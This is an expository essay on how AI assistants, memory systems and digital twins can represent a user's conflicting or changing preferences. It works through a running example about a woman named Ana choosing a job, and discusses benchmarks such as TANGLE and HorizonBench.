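The drawback is that the model now ranks very few options. Suppose Ana's employer offers her a four-day week, which scores 5 for her career, 10 for her family and 6 for her novel. Her present job scores 6, 9 and 2. Most people would expect her to welcome the change, since she gives up one point and gains five. But her present job scores higher for her career, so the model leaves the two options unranked.

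Wang's proposed solution to the Identification Problem builds the set differently. He starts from a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person in this position to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. In Wang's version, each member is a complete weighted sum, and the members differ only in the weight they give each priority. If they all favour the same option, the system has a preference. If they all find the options equal, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it reports that the choice is hard.

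The table below applies this to Ana, using four weightings that someone might consider permissible for her. Totals are comparable only within a column.

| Option | Equal weights | Career doubled | Family doubled | Novel doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: post abroad | 15 | 25 | 16 | 19 |
| A+: post abroad with trips home | 17 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| B: present job | 17 | 23 | 26 | 19 |
| C: part-time work | 18 | 19 | 25 | 28 |
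| Four-day week | 21 | 26 | 31 | 27 |

The four-day week now beats Ana's present five-day week in every column, and A+ still beats A, so the system can advise her to drop the five-day week and A. A+ beats the four-day week if her career counts double, and part-time work beats it if her novel counts double, so those three remain unranked. This describes her situation much better than a single winner or a list of nearly every option would.

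Ordinary machine learning ensembles also combine several models, but usually by taking a vote to get a more accurate answer. A vote would hide the disagreement that Wang wants to find. Engineers who design systems to be robust to unknown weights also consider many weightings, but unlike Wang, they assume that one weighting is correct.

Storing only the range of values that each option can take saves space, but it leaves no record of which values belong to the same weighting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include such interval-valued utilities among the possible alternatives to a single score. The weighted average for A ranges from 4 to 6.25 across the four weightings, and the average for A+ ranges from 4.75 to 6.75. A+ wins under every weighting, but a system can't determine this from the ranges alone because they overlap.

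Wang discusses the ensemble as a concept but has not built one. It would be slower and more expensive than a single model, and someone still has to decide which weightings to allow. Ana will look decided if the designer allows only small differences between them, and torn about everything if the designer allows large ones. The ensemble also doesn't measure how much a choice matters, so its members will disagree even about a black phone that looks slightly smarter at work and a grey one that is slightly easier to find at home. Wang would accept this, since he counts even a choice of holiday as hard in his sense, but an assistant needs to know which disagreements are worth raising with her.

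### Conflict and indifference as different states

Flanigan and Si build that distinction into their model. They study people who are asked how an automated decision rule should work, where a rule gives an answer for every case that may arise. In their main example, the rule decides which of two groups a runaway trolley spares. One person might want the rule to save as many people as possible, to protect her own relatives and to avoid putting a disproportionate share of the harm on any protected group. Each of these priorities ranks whole rules from best to worst.

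When she considers a particular case, the model keeps the evidence for each answer separate. Let $\Delta_j$ be how strongly priority $j$ favours $x$ over $y$, with a negative number if it favours $y$, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that priority. The evidence on each side is

$$s^+ = \sum_j w_j \max(\Delta_j, 0) \qquad\qquad s^- = \sum_j w_j \max(-\Delta_j, 0)$$

Flanigan and Si then calculate two quantities:

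$$r = s^+ + s^- \qquad\qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

A weighted sum would give only the difference $\kappa$. It would lose the total $r$, which measures how much evidence there was before the two sides cancelled. If $r$ falls below a threshold $\tau_r$, the person is indifferent. If $r$ is high enough but $\kappa$ is small in comparison, with $|\kappa| < \tau_\kappa r$, she is in conflict. Otherwise she prefers the side with more evidence. Many people would be in conflict if they had to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers, but indifferent about whether the trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

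To apply the same calculation to Ana, we divide her scores by ten, give her three priorities equal weight, and set $\tau_r$ to 0.05 and $\tau_\kappa$ to 0.25. For the phone, suppose one priority favours each colour by 0.03.

| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total $r$ | Difference $\kappa$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or present job | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0 | Conflict |
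| Black phone or grey | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |
| Four-day week or present job | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.13 | Prefers the four-day week |
| A+ or A | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Prefers A+ |

The job and the phone, which the Bradley-Terry model could not distinguish, now have different entries. If both thresholds are zero, conflict and indifference become impossible, and the model predicts choices exactly as Bradley-Terry does.

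These results depend on where the thresholds are. With $\tau_r$ at 0.25, the model would classify Ana as indifferent between A+ and A, because the trips home produce too little evidence to reach the threshold, even though nothing counts against them. As in a weighted sum, the total also depends on her priorities having comparable scales. The model therefore still has the problem of exchange rates, but it shows the conflict even when the two sides balance.

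### Priorities that single questions cannot reveal

An assistant often asks about one case at a time, such as whether to keep Tuesday evening free for the family. Flanigan and Si show that some priorities can't be detected from the answers to such questions. Their proof uses two goods shared between two people, but the same numbers apply to Ana's evenings.

Suppose Ana has two free evenings a week, Tuesday and Thursday, and can spend each with her family or on her novel. She mostly wants balance, so that neither is neglected, and this priority has 90% of the weight. The other 10% goes to a simple priority for family time. When her assistant asks only about Tuesday, balance favours family if Thursday goes to the novel, and the novel if Thursday goes to family. If Ana counts both possibilities equally, these cancel exactly, and the small priority for family time alone decides her answer. The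 same happens when the assistant asks only about Thursday, so she chooses family both times.

The assistant will conclude that she wants to spend both evenings with her family. That plan scores 0.10 on her own priorities, whereas one evening for each scores 0.95. Asking the same two questions a thousand times wouldn't help, because her answers are consistent with any weight on balance from zero up to just below 100%.

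Some priorities instead produce answers that mislead a learner. Suppose Ana wants 55% of her free evenings to go to her family and 45% to her novel. With two evenings, an even split is the closest she can get. But if asked about each evening separately, she would slightly prefer to spend it with her family, because giving it to the novel would miss her target by more. A learner that treats each evening separately would again give both to the family, even though its model would fit her answers perfectly.

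The proof assumes that the person gives equal weight to everything the rule might do in other cases. A real person asked about Tuesday might reply, "What am I doing on Thursday?", or might assume that Thursday will go as usual. Her answers would then give some information about balance. Still, an assistant that accepts only "family" or "novel" as answers can't record her question. It would learn more by showing her two whole weeks and asking which she prefers.

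Priorities such as fairness, balance and equal treatment are especially likely to disappear because they concern a pattern of decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that systems that add up rewards moment by moment can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise unless the engineer includes the promise in the description of every later moment.

### Letting people say that they cannot decide

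Some evidence suggests that people can be conflicted or indifferent, so it seems sensible to let them say so. Flanigan and Si reread the 20 interviews about kidney allocation from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, looking for signs of indecision such as changing direction, hedging or calling the choice difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 of the interviews, and eight people showed signs in two or more of their three decisions. In earlier experiments by other researchers, participants often used an "undecided" option when they had one.

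To test how useful such answers might be, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people, each with different weights on five known priorities. For each person, the decision rule had to select one of five candidates for a benefit. A learning program presented the simulated person with pairs of candidates, chosen because it predicted the answers would be informative, and estimated the person's weights from which candidate they favoured in each pair.

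The first test simulated undecided people who had to choose anyway. Some flipped a coin, some fell back on their most important priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program had no information about these habits, and its errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error.

| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst loss in a single decision |
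|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Used their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the candidate most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are shares of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst losses are shares of the largest such gap. Forcing an answer did little harm over a long run of small decisions, but a user facing one large decision has more reason to worry about the final column. The habits also affected the inferred weights differently. When people fell back on their most important priority, the program gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. An assistant could make the same mistake about Ana if she said "career" whenever she was too torn to choose.

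The next simulations compared programs that used reports of indecision with programs that did not. The figures below are for moderate thresholds, both set at 0.4. The error is the sum of the differences between the true and inferred weights, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Program | Error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of conflict and indifference | 0.014 | 0.03% |
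| Forces a choice, with ideal noise | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The program that used the reports brought its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, while the other two were still well above that after 100. This difference matters because few users would answer a hundred questions. An ordinary answer shows only which side is heavier, but an answer such as "I'm torn" shows that the two sides nearly balance, which narrows down the possible weights.

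The program learned almost as quickly when people could only answer "undecided", without saying whether they were torn or didn't care. For learning weights, that partly answers Wang's doubt about whether ordinary users could label their own indecision. An assistant would still need the distinction to decide whether to pick for someone.

All of this evidence on learning speed comes from simulated people, who reported their indecision accurately apart from some random noise. Real people might press "undecided" to avoid thinking. The program also knew all five priorities from the start. It chose its own questions, which may have increased the benefit, since reports of indecision might be less informative if the questions were chosen at random. When the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, the program that forced a choice did better, but only on the assumption that such people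 could still give well-behaved answers.

The way Flanigan and Si measured losses has a further limit. They compared each decision with the one that had the highest weighted sum of the person's true priorities, but stated that the person may not prefer that decision overall. Someone in real conflict may have no such standard. The simulations therefore show that a program can learn weights faster if people are allowed to decline to choose, but they don't show how well those weights settle a choice.

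### Asking for priorities and the reasons behind them

In the simulations, the program started with a list of priorities, but Ana's assistant would have to find out what hers are. Flanigan and Si propose that the assistant ask her to describe in her own words how it should and should not act for her, then turn each point into a priority with its own ranking. It would then ask her to compare some options and explain her answers. If an explanation revealed something new, such as a wish for balance, the assistant would add it to the list and reinterpret her earlier answers.

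This would solve the problem of the two evenings, because the assistant would know about balance before it asked about Tuesday. Ana could also read the list and correct it, which she can't do with a set of learned numbers. Flanigan and Si have not tested the procedure with people. They acknowledge that turning a sentence into a ranking is the weak point, since one sentence can often become several rankings. "Family comes first" could mean that Ana would never accept a job with a low family score, or only that family should count double.

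*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs to store the reasons behind a person's priorities as well as the priorities themselves. A ranking can record that someone puts honesty above convenience, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. Plain text can include the reason, but the format doesn't require it or specify how two statements are related. The paper gives the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam when the system has been instructed to "be helpful". That instruction is consistent with giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

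Thick models of value are a proposed way to record values in a fixed structure while leaving the content to the person. One such structure records what someone pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them. In a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether those words were kind or supportive. Asking them to rank outcomes would have divided them, and asking them to state their values might have produced slogans. The method counts something as a value only if the person doesn't want it merely as a means to something else.

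For Ana, this could change the table itself. Suppose the interviewer asks why her career matters and she says it pays for her daughter's education. The career column then partly measures something she wants for her family, and adding the columns counts it twice. If her daughter wins a scholarship, Ana has much less reason to take the post abroad. But if she says she loves being good at something difficult, the scholarship doesn't affect that reason. An assistant couldn't predict this difference from any set of scores for the present four jobs.

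Recording reasons can also show that two values conflict less than they seemed to. Edelman and colleagues suggest that honesty and tact might both fall under respect for the person one is talking to, which would explain when each should come first. That would be a discovery if the user recognised it, but if she merely agreed when the system proposed it, it could equally be false coherence. Edelman and colleagues warn of a version of this danger in long conversations, where it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted from the AI.

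A stricter format also excludes some of what a user wants. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions, which protects users from having their scrolling counted as a wish to scroll. But somebody must decide which of Ana's wishes qualify, and her assistant still needs a record of the rest, just as it would need a record of the desires that Frankfurt lets a person reject. It could keep them in the model under a different label. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples, so it is too early to say whether records in this format describe real users better than ordinary notes do.

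A model that stores a user's reasons still needs a way to get from several values to a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling people's decisions in three stages. The person first judges the options separately under each value. They then combine these judgements as far as they are willing to in that situation, perhaps leaving some options unranked, and finally decide what to do. They can combine the judgements using rules other than a weighted sum. For example, Ana might refuse any job that scores below 5 for her family and take the best remaining one for her career. Of the original four jobs, that would be her present one. A model that stores the combining step separately could also record that she readily trades money against time when booking a flight but refuses to do so when choosing a job.

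### Too many selves

If a model can contain several priorities, a designer can explain any awkward choice by adding another. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler (2002) show how easily this can happen in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. In their model, a person has several rankings and can use a different one for each menu of options. The rankings explain the person's choices if, for every menu, the chosen option comes top in at least one of them. The paper proves that, with $N$ options, $N-1$ rankings are always enough to explain any pattern of choices.

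With Ana's first three jobs, that means two rankings. Suppose she chooses the post abroad (A) when all three are available. Consider these rankings:

- A above C above B
- B above C above A

The first ranking explains her choice from the full menu. The two rankings order every pair of jobs in opposite ways, so one of them explains whichever job she picks from a pair. There are 24 possible patterns of choice from the full menu and the three pairs. A single ranking can produce only six of them, but two suitably chosen rankings can account for any of the 24, even if she chose at random.

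So even if an "ambitious self" and a "domestic self" together explain all of Ana's choices among these jobs, that isn't evidence that she has either. Single-score models are open to the same mistake if nothing limits the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, the purchases fit a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. Such a function can't predict what the shopper would do in any other situation, even though it explains these purchases.

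The theorem doesn't count against plural models with further requirements, because Kalai and colleagues let the person switch rankings between menus for no reason. If a designer has to specify beforehand when each priority applies, or how the priorities combine, the model rules out many patterns of choice and can turn out to be wrong. A priority should also predict choices it wasn't introduced to explain. If Ana's career matters to her, it should affect which courses she takes and which invitations she accepts, as well as which job she chooses. Her own account is also evidence. She may be wrong about herself, but if she doesn't recognise a priority even after her assistant has shown her the choices that suggested it, the assistant should treat it as tentative.

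An unsupported priority is especially harmful when a model requires all its rankings to agree, because adding a ranking can remove agreements but never create one. Suppose Ana ignores two emails about cheap flights, and her assistant infers a fourth priority, a dislike of travelling. The post abroad with paid trips home (A+) was better than the same post without them (A) on everything Ana had said she cared about. But A+ involves more flights, so the new priority ranks it lower, and the model can no longer recommend it over A.

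## How memory systems and digital twins handle contradictions

Ana could find the dislike of travelling in her user model and delete it, but she would be less likely to notice a missing priority. She talks to her assistant for months about the post abroad, her daughter and her novel. Rereading all of that for every question would be slow and expensive, so the assistant keeps a selection of short statements. If the selection contains only one side of a conflict, she will get confident answers and have no obvious reason to question them.

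### Where a memory can lose a conflict

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system's work into four steps. A language model extracts statements about the user from a conversation, and the system stores them. The system updates them after later conversations. When the user makes a request, it retrieves the statements that seem relevant, and a model uses them to write the answer.

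Suppose a man planning lunch with a client in March says he wants somewhere quiet. In May, when he is meeting friends, he says he wants somewhere lively. The system can lose this pattern at any step:

- When it extracts the first statement, it may store "prefers quiet restaurants" and leave out the client.
- When it updates in May, it may take the new statement for a change of mind and replace "quiet" with "lively".
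- If it keeps both statements, it may retrieve only the one whose wording is closest to his next request.
- If it retrieves both, the model writing the answer may still pick one and book a table.

A mistaken retrieval affects one answer, but an overwritten statement is lost permanently unless the system has kept the original conversations. In AlpsBench, a system can keep a memory unchanged, add a new one or modify an old one. Xiao and colleagues describe conflicts as something to resolve by updating outdated memories. Adding "lively with friends" would preserve both preferences, but the system would first have to recognise that the March statement is not outdated.

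The tests use 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. Even the strongest models reached a limit in how well they updated memories, and retrieval became much less accurate as the number of irrelevant memories grew. Each retrieval question has only one correct memory, so these results don't show how often a system would find both sides of a conflict.

Another approach is to keep competing statements and rank them. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, tried this with the photo and video archives of seven people, who had added notes on what was happening and how they felt. In their system, ChronoProfiler, a language model labels each statement about the user as new, a duplicate, an update or a conflict. Every entry keeps the dates on which it came up, and from these the system calculates three numbers:

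$$s_{\text{sup}} = 1 - e^{-n/\tau_s} \qquad s_{\text{dur}} = 1 - e^{-d/\tau_d} \qquad s_{\text{rec}} = e^{-r/\tau_r}$$

$n$ is the number of mentions, $d$ is the time between the first and the last, and $r$ is the time since the last. The three constants $\tau$ set how quickly each number changes. The system takes a weighted average, giving more weight to whichever number varies most among the user's entries. It then rescales the results so the user's lowest entry gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

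The table applies this to Ana with invented figures, as if these entries were her only ones. The weights are equal, and the constants are 5 mentions, 12 months and 6 months.

| Priority | Mentions | First to last mention | Since last mention | Average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 20 | 36 months | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Career | 10 | 2 months | 0 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Novel | 4 | 36 months | 6 months | 0.62 | 0 |

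The novel gets a score of zero, though Ana has wanted to write it for as long as she has talked about her family. The score measures how often and when a subject came up, and someone with no time to write has little reason to mention her novel. Some entry always comes last, though in a profile with hundreds of entries it probably wouldn't be the novel. Favouring old and often repeated wishes is also a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It works better for a man who ate one steak after years as a vegetarian than for a man who has just given up vegetarianism. Still, ChronoProfiler passes the scored entries on to the model that writes the answer, so an assistant could bring up the novel, which would be impossible if a later statement had replaced that entry.

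Companies that sell assistants have used both lists of facts and summaries. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would draw on a user's past conversations and a list of saved memories, which the user can read and delete. When Anthropic introduced memory for its assistant Claude later that year, it offered a summary that users could edit and a separate memory for each project. Separate memories would suit the man with the two kinds of restaurant if he kept his clients and friends in different projects, but they would do little for Ana, because her choice of job affects every project she has. Gwern Branwen (2026) complains in *Guardian Angels* that chatbots' memory features typically store simple facts, such as that the user lives in San Francisco.

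### Cases with no single right answer

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, TANGLE, tests what assistants do when a user's memories conflict and the request doesn't settle the conflict. It has 541 cases about 40 invented people. In 193 cases, a preference depends on a setting that the request leaves out. In 121, the person keeps going back and forth. In the remaining 227 (42%), sources conflict, as when someone has verbally promised an exception to a written insurance policy. These last cases are mostly about records such as deliveries, deadlines and custody arrangements. A phone call could often settle them, so they are less informative about people who want incompatible things.

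Ethan, a retired accountant, is one of the people who go back and forth. He logged every expense for about three weeks, gave up, and for the next six weeks only checked his bank balance. He tried again and lasted two weeks, then tried with category budgets and lasted ten days. His income did not change, and switching apps made no difference. He now asks for the smartest way to set up a budget tracking system that is simple enough to maintain. A personal AI should point out the cycle, ask what makes logging a burden, and suggest a small experiment that he can easily abandon. Telling him to set up category budgets and log every purchase would be a poor answer, because he has just stopped doing that.

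To separate poor memory from poor judgement, Yang and colleagues first gave the models everything they needed. Each of five models received 8 to 11 memories about the case, mixed with six others from the same area of the person's life that had no bearing on the conflict. Two further models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then marked every answer from 0 to 4 on five points:

- whether it identified the conflict
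- whether it explained the conflict from the evidence
- whether it was as confident as the evidence allowed
- whether it asked for the missing information
- whether it kept to what the memories contained

The maximum was therefore 20, and even the best model averaged less than 15.

| Kind of conflict | Cases | Average marked by GPT-5.4 | Average marked by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference depends on the setting | 193 | 14.79 | 14.96 |
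| Sources disagree | 227 | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Person goes back and forth | 121 | 10.81 | 10.14 |

Models were better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it. On cases like Ethan's, they scored over 3.5 out of 4 for staying faithful to the memories, but between 0.65 and 1.03 for expressing suitable confidence and no more than 0.69 for asking the user. They could accurately recount every budget Ethan had abandoned and then recommend another as though he would stick to it.

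The size of this gap depends partly on the marking scheme, which gives answers without a question zero for asking. Some users would rather have a decent suggestion about budgeting than a question. The low marks for confidence are harder to dismiss, because an assistant doesn't need to ask Ethan anything to acknowledge that he may give up again.

Irrelevant memories made the answers slightly worse. Across 60 cases, adding the six unrelated memories lowered the average total from 13.26 to 12.63 in GPT-5.4's marking and from 13.35 to 12.48 in Claude's. Scores for noticing the conflict fell less than scores for asking about it. In one case, Riley, a student, keeps returning to the same 30-minute piano routine and dropping it. With the extra memories, GPT-4o recommended pop arrangements, printed fingering guides and daytime practice, all of which Riley likes, but still did not explain why the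 routine kept failing. The extra memories raised GPT-5.4's mark for the answer from 8 to 11 and lowered Claude's from 9 to 7. A user might well prefer the answer with the extra memories too, since its many personal details suggest that the assistant knows her.

### How much of a conflict the memory keeps

An assistant in ordinary use doesn't start with a complete set of memories. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model turn the same material into conversations, about 64 per person, spread over 10 to 18 months. They ran these through four memory systems and checked whether the retrieved memories still showed the whole conflict. For a case like Ethan's, the memories had to include several phases of the cycle, and for a preference that depends on the setting, they had to include both settings.

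| Memory system | Share of conflicts kept intact |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

With the weakest system, more than half the conflicts lost at least one essential part before reaching the answering model. The remaining memories could still be accurate and relevant. For example, an assistant that knows only that Ethan is now checking his balance once a week can give sensible advice about weekly checks. When the systems kept the whole conflict, models identified and explained it about equally well whichever system they used, so much of the difference between the systems comes from what they store and retrieve. Someone choosing a memory system for Ana should find out how often it loses part of a conflict, as well as how many isolated facts it can recall.

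Results may be worse for real users than these figures suggest. The conversations had to include every detail of the original memories in the user's own words, but real people leave a lot unsaid. Xiao and colleagues also find invented dialogues in general too explicit, as well as too alike.

Yang and colleagues also tested simple rules for choosing a side. They applied "trust the latest" to people who go back and forth, "trust the majority" to preferences that depend on the setting, and a fixed order of trust to sources that disagree. Each rule chose one side in every case it applied to. For Ethan, the latest behaviour is only the current phase of the cycle. Counting memories was no better a guide, because the count was tied in 28.0% of the cases about settings, and the margin was at most one memory in 71.5%. Even a clear majority might only mean that someone eats with clients more often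 than with friends. Looking for opposite words in the memories found only 18.1% of the conflicts.

Every case was written to have no right side, so any rule that always picks one was bound to do badly. Trusting the latest statement may still be a reasonable rule in general, but the result shows that a designer who applies it to every disagreement can't assume the exceptions will be harmless. Yang and colleagues propose letting the model choose a suitable action for each conflict instead.

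TANGLE's people, memories and conversations are all synthetic, and its judges are language models. Nobody has yet asked real people in Ethan's position which answer helped them. Two human markers who used the same scheme on a sample agreed exactly on 59.1% of the marks and to within one point on 85.8%. That is good enough to support the large differences between kinds of conflict, but a half-point difference between two models is weak evidence.

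### When the newest preference is the right one

Most memory tests instead treat only one side of a contradiction as correct. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally, a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. In the paper's main example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The model then has to choose the best of five replies to her next question, one of which suits her old preference. Only her new preference counts as correct, because the program that generated the conversations gives each user one value for each preference at a time.

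The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. They could score that low because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all answered wrongly without the conversations. All 25 were less accurate on preferences that had changed, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking randomly among the four wrong replies. The models consistently had trouble updating, but this problem was small compared with their general difficulty with these questions.

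Tests of newer models show the failure more directly. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. Astra scored 27.0% and Argon 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Both models could evidently use the new preference once the user had stated it, but they often failed to infer it from the event.

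Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% when a standard keyword search selected passages from it. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, less than the 22.1% expected from picking passages at random. A conversation about becoming a chief executive shares no distinctive words with a question about whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant may miss one side of Ana's conflict in the same way. If she asks about relocation costs, a keyword search is unlikely to retrieve the conversation about her daughter's last years at home.

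To find out how often real preferences change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named something new that they planned to do and six preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after doing it. The researchers counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of 470 events, and some of those ratings might have moved anyway, as the answers to the kidney questions did. In the benchmark, by contrast, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. Training an assistant to do well on the benchmark could easily make it expect too much change. If Ana mentions a promotion, the assistant should consider that her priorities may have shifted, but they probably have not, or at least not by enough to meet the study's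 threshold.

People can't always infer the new preference either. Three people read the old preference and the user's account of the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. The test is therefore fair in most cases, but for about one question in eight, most readers did not choose the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, go further and take marks off for mentioning outdated memories. Over three months, each simulated user in their benchmark, Memora, goes through about 1,171 changes of memory, of which 63% add something, 18% update it and 19% delete it. If $P$ is the share of required current information that an answer includes, and $A$ is the share of outdated information that it correctly leaves out, the score is

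$$\max\left(0,\; P - \frac{N_f}{N_p + N_f}\,(1-A)\right)$$

where $N_p$ is the number of things the answer must include and $N_f$ the number it must leave out. Suppose an answer has to include four things and leave out two. If it includes all six, it scores $1 - \tfrac{2}{6} = 0.67$.

This penalty is sensible in Uddin and colleagues' example, where a user has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films and wants something else to watch. It would be a bad penalty for Ana if the benchmark treated last month's interest in part-time work as outdated because she spent this week discussing the post abroad, since an assistant would then lose marks for reminding her of both. Uddin and colleagues found that the models and memory systems they tested often reused invalid memories. That is a real fault, but whether a memory is invalid depends on why the user's statements differ.

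*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) infers preferences from more than a million anonymised social media interactions. It uses a language model to guess several possible preferences from each interaction, then keeps those with enough support from other interactions. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as a long look, counts for half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points of explicit evidence (20 likes) or 50 points of implicit evidence (100 long looks). Contradictory evidence weakens the case for a preference, but isolated contradictions count as noise. Ana's novel might never qualify as a lasting preference under this rule, because she does so little about it.

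The strictness is reasonable because a contradiction in the record may be a disagreement between two people. To protect privacy, the dataset that Jiang and colleagues used combines the histories of about ten people with overlapping interests and draws each simulated user from the mixture. This procedure also limits what the benchmark can show about how one person contradicts himself, because it removes most signs that a user wants different things. Each user's manner does vary slightly between Instagram, Facebook, Threads and a chatbot, with changes in length, emoji and how much the user reveals, so the simulated users may still present themselves differently to different audiences.

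Trusting the newest information is correct when only one value can be true at a time and the old and new evidence are about the same thing, as with an address or the diet of the woman who became a vegetarian last year. It is also correct when users say they have changed their minds or ask the assistant to forget something. The rule fails when both statements can be true, as with the two kinds of restaurant, or when the person is likely to go back. Before overwriting anything, an assistant could check whether the user said the new statement replaces the old one and whether both came from the same setting. If it can't tell, keeping both statements with their dates and circumstances is usually safer, because the assistant can remove one later.

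None of these benchmarks alone shows whether an assistant can tell a change from a conflict. TANGLE has no cases with a settled answer, so an assistant that treated every question as open would lose no points for false alarms. HorizonBench never penalizes an assistant for assuming that a new preference completely replaces the old one.

### Whether a digital twin can be as inconsistent as its original

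A digital twin has to produce the person's answer itself, so how researchers score its answers matters even more. In a 2024 simulation, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model each transcript. They then asked the people and their twins the same survey questions, and asked the people again two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own first answers when asked again.

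Dividing by people's own consistency is fair in one respect, since nobody should expect a twin to predict a slip of the finger. But it treats all inconsistency as a limit on measurement, and it favours twins that are more consistent than their originals. Suppose someone is torn over a question with two answers and gives the more frequent one with probability $p$, independently each time. She agrees with herself on two occasions with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A twin that always gives the more frequent answer agrees with her with probability $p$, which is never lower when $p$ is at least one half:

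$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (2p-1)(1-p) \ge 0$$

If Ana chooses the post abroad on 60% of days and her present job on the rest, her choices on two randomly picked days match 52% of the time. A twin that always says "abroad" matches her 60% of the time, which is 115% of her own consistency. A twin that varied its answers in the same proportions as she does would score lower, matching her only 52% of the time. On the hard kidney questions, where people made their usual choice about 87% of the time, a twin that always gave the usual answer would match them about 87% of the time, compared with 77% for one that varied as they did.

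Today's twins are well below this point, so it doesn't explain their errors. But the calculation shows that a twin could get a perfect score on the usual test and still misrepresent everyone who is torn. A better test would ask Ana the same question on ten different days, as the kidney studies did, ask her twin ten times, and compare how often she and the twin gave each answer.

Twins can also differ from one another less than the people they represent do. In the large evaluation by Peng and colleagues, twins were poor at telling individuals apart, and their answers were usually less spread out than the real ones. If a twin mostly gives the answer that a typical person of Ana's age and profession would give, we can't infer from its steadiness how settled she is. Zhou and colleagues, using years of photographs and their owners' comments, also found that both models and memory systems were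 consistently weak at predicting what someone would choose in a new situation.

### A model trained to be one person

Branwen thinks digital twins disappoint mainly because developers build them from general assistants and give them too little to learn from. He proposes "guardian angels", models that learn to think and write like one user, the principal, and act on that person's behalf. A guardian angel would screen messages for scams, direct other AI agents and write drafts that its principal could sign. He argues it would be trustworthy because it shared its principal's values, and harder to trick because it would have one clear principal. For example, it would have no reason to email its principal's passwords to a stranger if the principal would never do so.

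The proposed system would keep a log of everything relevant, including commands, documents, questions and answers, and only ever add to it. Developers would train the model further on each new entry, so that it doesn't have to look up what it has learned. Several versions of the model would run side by side, and where they disagreed, the system would treat itself as uncertain and ask the principal. It would ask many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. Branwen expects a proper version to cost more than $1,000 a month. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype based on his own writing, including more than a million chat messages, but there are no results so far.

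For a user with conflicting wishes, the log is a clear improvement on most memory systems. What Ana said about promotion one evening can't overwrite what she said about her daughter on a Sunday, and a later, better model can learn from the whole record again. A model that predicts what Ana would write doesn't have to rank her wishes, so it could also reproduce her ambivalence, arguing for the post abroad in one draft and against it in the next.

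When such a model is unsure what is good or bad, Branwen writes, "you just ask your principal", and if that isn't enough, ask more questions. This works when the user knows the answer. If Ana is torn, her answer depends on the day, and the training then makes one day's answer part of the model. Branwen counts it as an advantage that a corrected model need never make the same mistake again, but the model might never again suggest that Ana stay at home because she rejected the idea once, on the day after a good meeting. The developers could not detect this problem from disagreement between the versions either, since the versions could disagree because Ana is divided or because they were trained on too little of her writing.

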